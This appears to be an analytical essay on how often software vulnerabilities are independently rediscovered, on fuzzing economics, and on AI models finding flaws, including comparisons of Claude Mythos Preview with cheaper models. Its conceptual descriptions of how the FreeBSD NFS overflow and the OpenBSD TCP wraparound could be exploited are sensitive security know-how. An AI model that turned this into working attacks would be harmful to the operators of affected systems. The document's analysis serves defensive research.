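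The flaws that Google and Mozilla found themselves also differed in kind from those that outsiders reported. In Chromium, internal reports most often (32.5%) involved reading or writing outside the memory set aside for some data, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already freed. In Firefox, internal reports most often concerned the part that turns JavaScript into fast machine code, while outsiders most often reported flaws in the part that represents web pages. The differences were statistically significant in both browsers, so the two groups seem to complement each other. Differences in tools and access could explain this result as easily as differences in skill.

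Evidence conflicts on whether the most severe flaws have the fewest finders, as might be expected if the best researchers find flaws that others can't. In figures that the bounty platform Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues, the most severe class of flaw had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two classes. But Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rates in Chromium and were among the most often rediscovered in Firefox. They suggested that higher rewards draw more hunters to severe flaws. Severity measures how much damage a flaw can do, and a severe flaw may still be easy to find.

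| Source | Sample | Share rediscovered | Window | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 credited Microsoft flaws | 7.7% | Until the patch, usually under three months | Misses reports that Microsoft did not credit |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 flaws in four products | 12.7% | Until the patch | Mostly leaves out less severe flaws, which may overlap more |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 secret zero-days | 0.87%, 5.7% and 40% | 90 days, one year and 14 years | Misses finds that other parties kept secret |
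| Atefi and colleagues | 31,424 browser reports | 4.3% to 12.4% | Mostly until the patch | Misses finds that nobody reported |

Earlier estimates of the rediscovery rate were lower. Finifter and colleagues estimated it at 4.6% for Chrome in 2013, and a simulation presented by HackerOne and academic researchers in 2015 gave 9% for immature software and less than 1% for mature software. All of these studies leave out most of what attackers find. If attackers often find the same flaws as everyone else, the true rates are higher.

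### Does a low rate show that the finders were exceptional?

A low rate of duplicate discovery doesn't show that top researchers find flaws the crowd misses, because ordinary searchers can produce a low rate too. If a program has 10,000 equally easy flaws and 100 equally good hunters each find ten at random, the chance that at least one of the other 99 hunters also finds a given hunter's flaw is 1 − 0.999^99, or about 9.4%. That is close to the rates in the browser data, although this imaginary crowd has no elite researchers and no hard flaws.

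Separating skill from luck would require comparing how often other people rediscover the flaws found by top hunters and those found by occasional ones. If the top hunters' flaws were rediscovered much less often, in the same software and over the same period, their contribution would be hard to replace. None of the four studies reports this comparison, but it should be possible for browsers because Atefi and colleagues' data identify who reported each flaw.

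A low rate hurts defenders whether it comes from skill or luck, because finding and fixing flaws then removes few of those an attacker holds. Suppose an attacker has ten secret flaws, and public searching has a 5.7% chance of uncovering each one in a year. On average, defenders will remove about half a flaw, and there is a 56% chance that the attacker still has all ten. At Android's rate of 21.9%, they will remove about two. The attacker needs only one, so even the higher rate provides little protection against someone who holds many. Rescorla's paper, in its account of earlier work, describes the same imbalance, with a defender having to work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent a single break-in.

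Defenders gain more against attackers who have no stockpile of flaws and are still looking for one to use. Herr and colleagues calculated that Android had 287 recorded high and critical flaws in 2016. At a rediscovery rate of 6%, another party would have found about 17 of them, compared with 63 at 21.9%. Because most recorded rediscoveries come soon after the first report, a patch in the first week would prevent many more of these attacks than a patch in the third month.

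Using these rates also assumes that attackers search much as hunters do. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All of the Chromium ones affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of the flaws that outside hunters reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports, and attackers most often exploited XPConnect, a component in which outsiders rarely reported flaws. These numbers are small, and investigators are more likely to notice attacks on the versions that the public uses. The differences still suggest that defenders should care about which flaws hunters find as well as how many.

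### Project Zero

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 as a small team of full-time researchers who look for zero-days in widely used software, including other companies' products. Because the team publishes its reports, one could test whether it finds flaws that others miss by counting how many of its finds other people had independently reported before the patch. None of the four studies did this, so the evidence is limited to a few individual cases.

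Some of Project Zero's finds in Android probably overlapped with other people's. Android's security bulletins credited members of several security teams, including Project Zero, and Herr and colleagues thought these people were a likely source of some of the duplicates in Google's internal records. They gave no separate count for Project Zero.

More than one team can find even a difficult flaw. Gal Beniamini, who later joined Project Zero, found a flaw in the part of Qualcomm's phone chips that is meant to stay secure even if the rest of the phone does not. Qualcomm's own staff found it too. Jann Horn of Project Zero discovered Meltdown, a processor flaw that became public in January 2018 and let programs read memory that should have been off limits. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and at the German company Cyberus Technology found it independently.

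The other finders in these cases were specialists, like both finders of Heartbleed. Elite researchers may therefore be fairly interchangeable with one another but still hard for an ordinary crowd to replace. However, famous cases are a poor guide to how often several people find the same flaw, because those flaws make better stories than flaws with a single finder.

Project Zero's work also affects what other people find. In 2017 two of its members, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich, were reporting flaws in the Malware Protection Engine, the Microsoft program that scans files for malicious software. Herr and colleagues remarked that anyone following the pair's work would have concluded that the program had more flaws to find. If others then found some, their finds would appear in the records as separate discoveries, even though Project Zero had shown them where to look.

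## When can many weak searchers match one strong one?

Low rediscovery rates don't show whether a crowd could do without its best members, but simple arithmetic shows what the crowd would need. Suppose that a searcher has a fixed chance p, the discovery probability, of finding a given flaw in one attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

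If a strong searcher has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, it takes 69 weaker searchers with a 1% chance each to do as well, or 693 with a 0.1% chance each. If the weaker searchers have no chance of finding the flaw, adding more of them doesn't help.

Independent searchers' contributions add up if each is measured as −ln(1 − p), where p is the searcher's chance of success and ln is the natural logarithm. The strong searcher, with a 50% chance, contributes 0.693, and a searcher with a 1% chance contributes 0.01005, so about 69 of the weaker searchers match the strong one. Enough weak searchers can therefore fully make up for a lack of skill, provided that everyone has some chance, the attempts are independent and somebody recognises the right answer when it comes up.

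### Measuring the discovery probability

An AI model can search the same code a hundred times, starting fresh each time, which a person can't do. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested this on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He selected about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, told each model what kind of flaw to look for, and ran each one 100 times. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

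At these rates, nine runs of o3 or 23 runs of Sonnet 3.7 would give a better than even chance of finding the flaw, and three runs of Sonnet 3.7 would be about as likely to find it as one run of o3. These estimates are rough, because a model that succeeds in 3 runs out of 100 could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 8%.

Sonnet 3.5's 100 failures are the hardest result to interpret. A model with a 1% chance of success per run would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time, so 100 failures aren't enough to distinguish a model that needs 69 runs for an even chance of success from one that would never succeed. It takes about 300 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the chance per run is below 1%.

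The discovery probability also depends on how much code the searcher has to search. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines instead of 3,300, it found the same flaw in only one run out of 100. At that rate, an even chance of finding it would take 69 runs instead of nine. A weak searcher may therefore do much better if someone divides the code well, but doing so requires some idea of where flaws are likely to be.

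### Shared blind spots

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a strong searcher has a 50% chance of finding each, so she finds 50 on average. Each member of a crowd has a 1% chance of finding each of 60 flaws and no chance of finding the other 40. The crowd needs 179 members to find 50 flaws on average, and it will never find more than 60 however large it grows. If its members had no chance of finding 60 of the flaws instead of 40, the crowd could never match her average.

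SQLite, a widely used database program, contained a flaw from October 2000 until July 2022. According to Trail of Bits' *Stranger Strings* (2022), an attacker had to pass very long text to certain functions to exploit it. Even a thousand copies of a fuzzer that generates only short inputs couldn't trigger such a flaw.

Searchers can also be too similar without sharing a complete blind spot. If 69 people with a 1% chance each all reason in exactly the same way, they succeed or fail together, so their combined chance is 1% instead of the 50% they would have if they searched independently. Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of repeated attempts by AI models, treats this similarity as reducing the number of problems solved. It also allows for some problems that a model cannot solve no matter how many attempts it makes.

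An average discovery probability can hide flaws that a crowd is very unlikely to find. For example, the members of two crowds might each find 1% of the flaws per attempt on average. In the first crowd, every flaw has a 1% chance of being found per attempt, so 69 attempts find about half of them. In the second, a tenth of the flaws have a chance of about 10% and the rest have a chance of 0.01%, so 69 attempts find almost all of the easy flaws and hardly any others, about 11% in total.

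Experiments with AI models show the same effect on other kinds of task. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. The chance that any single problem remained unsolved fell with repeated attempts about as fast as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law, because the models had only a tiny chance of solving some problems on each attempt.

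Suppose that 69 attempts leave half of the flaws unfound. If all flaws are equally hard to find, 138 attempts leave a quarter and 207 leave an eighth. If the unfound share instead falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.5, each halving takes four times as many total attempts, so it takes 276 to leave a quarter and 1,104 to leave an eighth.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) is more encouraging for weak searchers. It plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic scale, for models of different sizes from the same family. The curves had similar slopes but were shifted sideways, so a smaller model could solve the same share as a larger one by making a roughly constant multiple of the larger model's attempts. However, the tasks were not searches for security flaws, and models from the same family probably find similar problems hard, whereas a crowd and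 an expert might miss quite different flaws.

### Flaws that need several insights

Some flaws require a searcher to realise several things at once. Exploiting PwnKit, for example, took more than noticing that pkexec mishandled an empty argument list.

Suppose finding a flaw takes three independent insights. A strong searcher has a 0.8 chance of having each one, so she finds the flaw with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. A weak searcher has a 0.1 chance of each, which gives a probability of 0.001. Matching the strong searcher takes about 717 separate attempts by weak searchers.

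If the weak searchers recognise correct partial results and share them, about 16 attempts are enough, because the three insights no longer have to come from the same person. The chance that at least one of 16 people has a given insight is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 0.81, slightly better than her 0.8.

Sharing matters even more for harder flaws. If a flaw takes five insights to find, the weak searchers would need about 39,700 separate attempts to match the strong one, but still only 16 if they pooled their work.

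However, this depends heavily on recognising a correct insight before anyone has the whole answer. If each of the 16 people offered a different idea for each of the three steps and nobody could tell which were right, the group might have to try 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. If the group recognised a correct insight only half the time, it would need 32 attempts instead of 16. Sharing can also make the searchers less independent, because a plausible wrong idea may mislead everyone.

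Heelan's experience shows how easily people overlook a partial result. His proposed fix for the flaw he had found cleared a reference to some memory after the program released it. An o3 report about a different, previously unknown flaw in ksmbd made him realise that this was insufficient, because two connections could share a session and one might use the memory before the other cleared the reference. He then found that some of o3's earlier reports had already pointed this out, while others had made the same mistake as him. He doubted that he would have read all the reports carefully enough to notice, because so many were false.

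### Who checks the reports?

In Heelan's first experiment, o3 produced 28 false reports in 100 runs, though his counts for o3 add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. If every searcher, weak or strong, made false reports at that rate, the number of false reports to check would grow with the number of attempts.

| Discovery probability | Attempts for an even chance | Expected false reports |
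|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.08 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 0.03 | 23 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 194 |

Suppose an expert has an even chance of success if she spends 40 hours searching the code herself, and needs one hour to check somebody else's report. Checking the reports of 69 searchers who each have a 1% chance would take her about 19 hours, less than searching herself. With 693 searchers at 0.1% each, checking would take 194 hours, so she would do better to search herself. The break-even point is a discovery probability of about 0.5% per searcher, even if the crowd is unpaid.

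A majority vote doesn't solve this. In Heelan's test, 66 of o3's 100 runs concluded that the code had no bug, so the vote would have rejected the 8 correct reports.

An automatic check solves this problem, or at least greatly reduces it. Heelan estimated that only about one report in fifty was useful when o3 searched the larger piece of code. But he told a commenter that even 99% nonsense wouldn't matter if the results could be verified, and compared using AI models in this way to fuzzing.

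### Fuzzing as a crowd of weak searchers

Each input a fuzzer generates is like an extremely weak searcher, with perhaps one chance in a billion of triggering a given flaw. A fuzzer can make up for this by trying enormous numbers of inputs, and crashes show which ones worked. Google had more than 25,000 machines running fuzzers, and by 2020 they had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects.

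Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much a larger crowd of this kind helps. They used more than four years of processor time to run two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL (american fuzzy lop), on almost 300 open-source programs. They simulated extra machines by running each fuzzer for longer and rescaling the times, so that six hours on one machine represented 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines can work together without loss, so the results are an optimistic estimate of how much extra machines help.

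Adding fuzzing machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same flaws. In one set of 25 programs with a known vulnerability each, 512 machines would have found in under a minute what took one machine five hours and 40 minutes. But each additional flaw found in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines. Böhme and Falk saw much the same pattern when they measured how much of a program's code the fuzzers reached, and in some programs the gains were even smaller.

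Their explanation uses the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for each flaw and adds up the results. Suppose one machine would take about one day to find the easiest flaw in a program and two days to find the next, with the time doubling for each flaw after that. In a single day, one machine will probably find one flaw, two machines two flaws, and four machines three. Finding ten in a day would take about 512 machines. If all the flaws were equally hard, the crowd would find most of them at about the same time, rather than about one more with each doubling of machines.

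Böhme and Falk simulated flaws whose difficulty varied in roughly this way, and their curves resembled the measured ones. They presented the simulation as an explanation, not a proof. The pattern also fits an older theory by Brady and colleagues, in which the number of bugs removed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

Böhme and Falk give an example in which Google has stopped finding bugs, then uses 100 times as many machines for a month and finds five more critical ones. An attacker using the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase in machines to find five that Google had missed. They estimated that an attacker with only twice Google's machines would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding one. Their law seems to imply a higher chance, because five finds in a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, is about 0.75 finds per doubling. Either way, a defender who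 has fuzzed a program heavily gets real protection against attackers who use the same tool.

Andrey Konovalov, who found many of the USB flaws in Linux, commented on the paper that finding new bugs faster would take a better fuzzer, not more copies of existing ones. Cornelius Aschermann, another fuzzing researcher, pointed out that a bug's difficulty depends on the fuzzer. One that knows the grammar of its input can reach code that a cruder one would need vastly more computing power to reach.

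Fuzzers also show how much sharing partial results can help. LibFuzzer and AFL keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it, so they can build on a first step towards a flaw. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers in parallel and found that they covered much more code when they shared these inputs immediately than when each kept its own. Without sharing, they did little better than fuzzers that kept no partial results. Sharing works because a machine can easily detect that an input has reached new code.

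Even with automatic checks, finding a bug creates work. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* adds the cost of sorting, filing and fixing bugs to that of machines and electricity, and compares the total with the cost of patching vulnerabilities that fuzzing could have prevented. A company might therefore sensibly stop fuzzing well before its machines stop finding bugs.

### The SQLite flaw that fuzzers missed

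In October 2024, SQLite's developers fixed a flaw found by Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers and Google had fuzzed the program for years.

SQLite's generate_series extension produces a list of numbers as if it were reading them from a table. SQLite normally numbers columns from zero but uses −1 for the row ID, and one function didn't allow for −1. As a result, a short query for a particular row ID made SQLite write just before the start of the memory reserved for the data.

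The team gave Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that remained. This approach, called variant analysis, improves the searcher's chance of finding a flaw by giving it a starting point. Big Sleep started from a change that was only loosely related to the flaw it eventually found. Its first test failed because an extension was missing, so it switched to generate_series, and the program crashed a few steps later. The underlying model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far weaker than the models of 2026.

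The fuzzers had missed the flaw mainly because two of the set-ups did not include the faulty code. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, tested a version of SQLite without the generate_series extension, and another set-up contained an older copy of the function without the mistake, so neither had any chance of finding the flaw. A third set-up would have tested the right code, but apparently few people used it.

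Project Zero then ran AFL on the right program for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. Adding the necessary keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary didn't seem to help much. AFL could find the flaw quickly only if it started with an input very similar to the crashing one. This was because the amount of code an input reached was a poor guide to how close it was to triggering the flaw, so AFL couldn't identify the partial results it needed.

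This is good evidence that a different kind of searcher can find what a large crowd of similar ones misses, but it doesn't show that fuzzing could never have found the flaw. On Google's 25,000 machines, 150 CPU-hours would take less than half a minute. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because SQLite immediately rejects most random text. Project Zero itself thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. And the flaw had not yet appeared in an official release, so most of those years of fuzzing took place before it existed.

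Big Sleep also had help recognising the error. The team gave it a version of SQLite with internal checks turned on, which stopped the program as soon as the column number went wrong. These checks help fuzzers too. Someone replying to Liang's *Bug* (2021), a report on SQLite's forum, recalled that AFL's creator found bugs in SQLite at a much higher rate after turning on its more than 6,000 checks.

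### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

How much a crowd helps also depends on what it is trying to achieve. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual contributions can combine, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems. A total-effort task depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, a best-shot task on the largest one, and a weakest-link task on the smallest. Varian's example is a city wall, whose strength may depend on its builders' total work or on the height of its lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest may matter.

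Finding a flaw is a total-effort task when searchers work independently and each has some chance of success, because their contributions, measured as −ln(1 − p), add up. It is closer to a best-shot task when only a few people have any chance. This goes slightly beyond Varian's model, which measures effort but not skill.

Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, suggested that vulnerability testing depends on the testers' combined effort, whereas the correctness of software may depend on the most careless programmer, who can introduce a vulnerability. They concluded that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. The advice to hire more testers is sound only if the new ones can find flaws that the existing ones miss.

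Even in a total-effort task, a larger crowd may not do more work. Suppose each company using a free library would be willing to pay for 100 hours of code review if nobody else did. Once one has paid, the others have no reason to pay for more. In Varian's model, if all the companies are alike, the total remains 100 hours whether there are two companies or two thousand, even though the amount of review that would be best for them collectively rises with their number. This is a more formal version of the complaint that everyone who used OpenSSL assumed someone else was checking it.

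Exploiting a flaw is usually closer to a best-shot task. An attacker needs one working exploit, and ten people who have each solved a different part of the problem don't have one unless they combine their work. Ryan Mallon noticed the mistake behind PwnKit years before Qualys worked out how to exploit it.

Defending a system is mostly a weakest-link task, because one remaining flaw may be enough to let an attacker in. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws and that each attempt, by either side, has a 1% chance of finding each one. An attacker needs four attempts for a better than even chance of finding at least one flaw, while a defender needs 337 for a better than even chance of finding all 20. Attackers may never discover some of the flaws, but the defender doesn't know which ones she can safely ignore.

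A defender may also survive by being a less attractive target than others. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game to the standard three, in which attackers go after only the least protected participants. This fits a criminal who would rob any company, but being better protected than others does little to help a company that a government has chosen to attack.

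Varian also considered a direct contest, in which success depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If defending costs little compared with what the defender stands to lose, and attacking costs a lot compared with what the attacker stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the reverse is true, the defender has to make the greatest effort she can, and the attacker continues anyway. The model assumes that an hour of defence cancels an hour of attack, which overstates the effectiveness of a defender who needs 337 attempts where the attacker needs four.

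## Did cheaper AI models find the same flaws as Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought attackers could do serious damage with the model, so it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. Other companies soon replied that much cheaper models could find some of the same flaws. If they were right, defenders without access to Mythos Preview might be able to use a crowd of weaker models instead.

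Nearly everyone who tested this sells a related product. Anthropic charges for its models and cites Mythos Preview in its security marketing, for example in *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. AISLE, a start-up in Prague, sells a system that finds and repairs flaws using widely available models. It has announced that it is joining Cohere, which builds its own models. Semgrep sells software that picks out suspicious code for a model to examine, and Semgrep (2026) acknowledges early access to several AI companies' unreleased models and a grant from OpenAI. Vidoc Security sells a tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Each company's conclusions suit its product, since Anthropic stresses the model and the other three stress the software and expertise around it.

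### How Anthropic searched

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos Preview in an environment with no internet connection that contained a program and its source code. They gave it a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and then either reported no flaw or demonstrated one.

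The team told each run to concentrate on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. They first had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that reads data from the internet might get a 5.

Most of the finds were memory errors, which the team could reliably confirm with AddressSanitizer, the checker that could have exposed Heartbleed. Another Mythos Preview run then checked whether each report was real and important, and professional security contractors examined the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to developers. Across the 198 reports they had reviewed by hand, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% and came within one level of it in 98%.

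The claim of thousands of serious flaws therefore depends largely on the model's own ratings. Readers can't check most of it yet, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when Anthropic published. Anthropic released digital fingerprints of some unpublished reports so it can later prove it had them in April.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues give no run count or cost for FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, and say only that the model scanned hundreds of its files over several hours.

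Mythos Preview, the strong searcher in this dispute, was therefore itself a crowd of many separate runs of one model. Most runs concentrated on files that did not contain the OpenBSD flaw, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Most of the $20,000 was spent searching elsewhere because the flaw's location was unknown.

### The two flaws

The FreeBSD flaw was 17 years old and affected the NFS server, which shares files over a network. The server copied the sender's credentials from each request into a 128-byte space whose first 32 bytes were already in use. That left 96 bytes, but the only length check allowed up to 400. An attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end, overwriting data that controls what the computer does next, and take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit without human help.

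FreeBSD's advisory of 26 March credited Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", which left open whether an older Claude model had found the flaw. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, from flyingpenguin, raised this doubt, then added that Carlini had confirmed that Mythos Preview found the flaw.

The flaw in OpenBSD was in its code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete. A receiving computer can report which stretches of data it has received, and the sending computer keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD did not check where a reported stretch began. If one report closed the only gap on the list and created a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed.

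An attacker could trigger that combination even though it looked impossible for a stretch to begin both at or before the existing gap and after the last byte received. TCP's position numbers wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion. If the attacker chose a starting position about 2.1 billion away from the real data, OpenBSD's comparisons went wrong and both conditions appeared to be true. The attacker could use this to crash machines remotely and repeatedly.

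Carlini and colleagues called the FreeBSD flaw "relatively straightforward" and the OpenBSD one "quite subtle". A searcher can find the FreeBSD flaw by noticing one bad length check. To find the OpenBSD flaw, a searcher must notice the missing check on the starting position, the missing list entry, and the wraparound that makes the crash possible.

### Small models and the right function

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, responded within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes isolating the faulty FreeBSD function and giving it to eight small or cheap models. He told them that the function handled credentials from the network and the sender controlled their length, then asked for a security assessment in a single question, without giving them tools. All eight found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers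 that make up a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of words).

Results on the OpenBSD function were mixed, with grades from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, which anyone can download, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD made. Kimi K2 explained much of the flaw and got an A−. DeepSeek R1 noticed the possible crash but dismissed the wraparound. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

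The prompt also helped the models with the hardest step. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester and bug bounty hunter, quotes its instruction to consider how the comparisons behave "with sequence number wraparound". Fort acknowledged giving hints and said the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

A reader named Chase Brower then reported that GPT-OSS-20b still claimed to find a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort tested this by giving six models both versions three times each. They found the flaw in the faulty version every time. GPT-OSS-120b correctly called the repaired version safe in all three runs, Qwen3 32B in two and Codestral 2508 in one. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never did. Of the 18 answers about the repaired function, 12 were false reports, many of which wrongly assumed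 that the length could be negative.

Those last three models labeled the function vulnerable both with and without the flaw. They described the real flaw correctly when it was there, so their answers were more useful than an identical warning every time, but a developer would still have to read each report closely to tell a real flaw from an invented one. The repaired function closely resembles the faulty one, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code.

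Fort concluded that performance is "jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one security task and poor at the next. For example, he gave more than 25 models a short program that looked open to SQL injection but was safe because it discarded the user's input. GPT-OSS-20b correctly identified it as safe, while GPT-OSS-120b and several much larger models did not. He first ran this test in May 2025, and some newer large models now pass it.

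### The thousand detectives

Fort argued that defenders should use cheap models to read everything, because those models can do much of the detection. He compared them to a thousand "adequate detectives" who between them can search every room, and expected such a group to catch more bugs than a single brilliant detective, who must first choose which rooms to search.

Weaker models can be run many more times for the same money. Fort estimated that GPT-OSS-120b was about 600 times cheaper than Mythos Preview, although he had to guess Mythos Preview's price. Suppose one Mythos Preview run has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in some piece of code, and both models use the same number of tokens per run. Then 600 independent runs of GPT-OSS-120b would cost the same, and together they would have the same chance of finding the flaw if each had just a 0.12% chance. But if those runs made false reports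 at the rate Heelan measured for o3, someone would have to check about 168 false reports.

The detective comparison also understates Mythos Preview, which did not have to find everything in one attempt. Anthropic worked down a ranked list of files and could pay for as many runs as it liked. A rich attacker could also pay for many runs of a strong model, so the argument favours using many cheaper models only when money is limited or the strong model is unavailable.

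### How much of the work is choosing the code?

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part himself by picking out the faulty function. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to separating a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Semgrep gave each model the whole file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per file. In 80 attempts, the models named the right function as their main finding only three times, and never explained the flaw completely. In another 18, they mentioned the function but put another supposed flaw first. How often a model mentioned the right function depended on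 the file. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned it in all eight attempts on OpenBSD and one on FreeBSD, while Opus 4.6 mentioned it in none on OpenBSD and seven on FreeBSD.

Semgrep then gave the models only the faulty function. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the overflow and a related problem with how the code rounds lengths in all eight attempts. No model got full marks, which required mentioning the 400-byte limit or calculating the 304-byte overflow, but the limit is set elsewhere in FreeBSD. Semgrep's headline, that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", therefore understates how well these models did on FreeBSD, unless being shown the right function counts as such a hint.

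It is fairer about OpenBSD. Even with only the right function to read, the models named all three parts of the flaw in four of 40 attempts, and in one of those DeepSeek R1 still concluded the code was safe. Most attempts by models other than Gemini found the missing check and the missing list entry. The part they usually missed was apparently the wraparound, which AISLE's prompt had mentioned. AISLE's hint may therefore have mattered as much as its choice of code.

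Semgrep's test has weaknesses too. A model that fails eight times in a row could still have up to about a 30% chance of finding the flaw on each attempt, so a few dozen attempts might have produced a success. Semgrep did not run the same test on Mythos Preview, so it is unknown how often it would have found either flaw in eight attempts at the right file, or how large the gap is between it and the other models.

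Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* suggests that software can do some of the work of narrowing the search. Vidoc Security chose the file, but the model divided it into pieces, and each piece got a separate run. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, and the faulty function was in the thirtieth. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three tries. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three tries, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts.

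Both models also reproduced a flaw in the encryption library Botan, but only partly reproduced one in FFmpeg and one in wolfSSL, another encryption library. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc Security did not count the false reports from the other pieces, which is a serious omission because most of the code in a real search does not contain the flaw.

### Searching a whole kernel for under $100

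Fort's *System Over Model* answers the objection with nano-analyzer, a program that reads every file. It uses a cheap model to write a short briefing on each file, search the file for flaws, and then review each suspected flaw several times. It never runs the code it examines. Software that gives a model context, instructions and checks in this way is called a harness.

He first tested nano-analyzer on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, running six models three times each on the faulty and repaired versions. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty file and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b had called the repaired function vulnerable every time in the earlier test, but it never did so with nano-analyzer. It missed the real flaw in one of three runs, either because it had a longer file to read or because the extra reviews rejected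 a correct report. The counts cover only reports of this flaw, so there may have been false reports about other parts of the file.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, isolated code | Faulty function, with context and hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep, function | Faulty function | Overflow and rounding problem found in 24 of 40 attempts | All three parts named in 4 of 40 attempts |
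| Vidoc Security | Whole file, which the model divided | Found in 6 of 6 attempts | Found in 3 of 6 attempts |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | Whole file, with a written briefing | Found in 13 of 18 runs | No result given |
| Semgrep, whole file | Whole file, with a plain request | Right function named first in 2 of 40 attempts | Right function named first in 1 of 40 attempts |

The models differ between tests, but the table suggests that a good harness makes up for much of the disadvantage of starting with a whole file, at least for the FreeBSD flaw. The OpenBSD flaw, which takes three insights, is still much harder for weaker models.

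Fort then ran nano-analyzer on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours. Model fees for this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the tests came to less than $100. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic reviews, and Fort examined the highest-ranked 30 to 40 with the help of AI coding assistants.

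Several of these were real bugs. One was in the same NFS code as the Mythos Preview flaw, and the code's maintainer confirmed it. Another was a memory error in networking code that was about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity. This is the best evidence that a weak model can find new flaws without being told where to look, though stronger models and a human expert helped sort the results.

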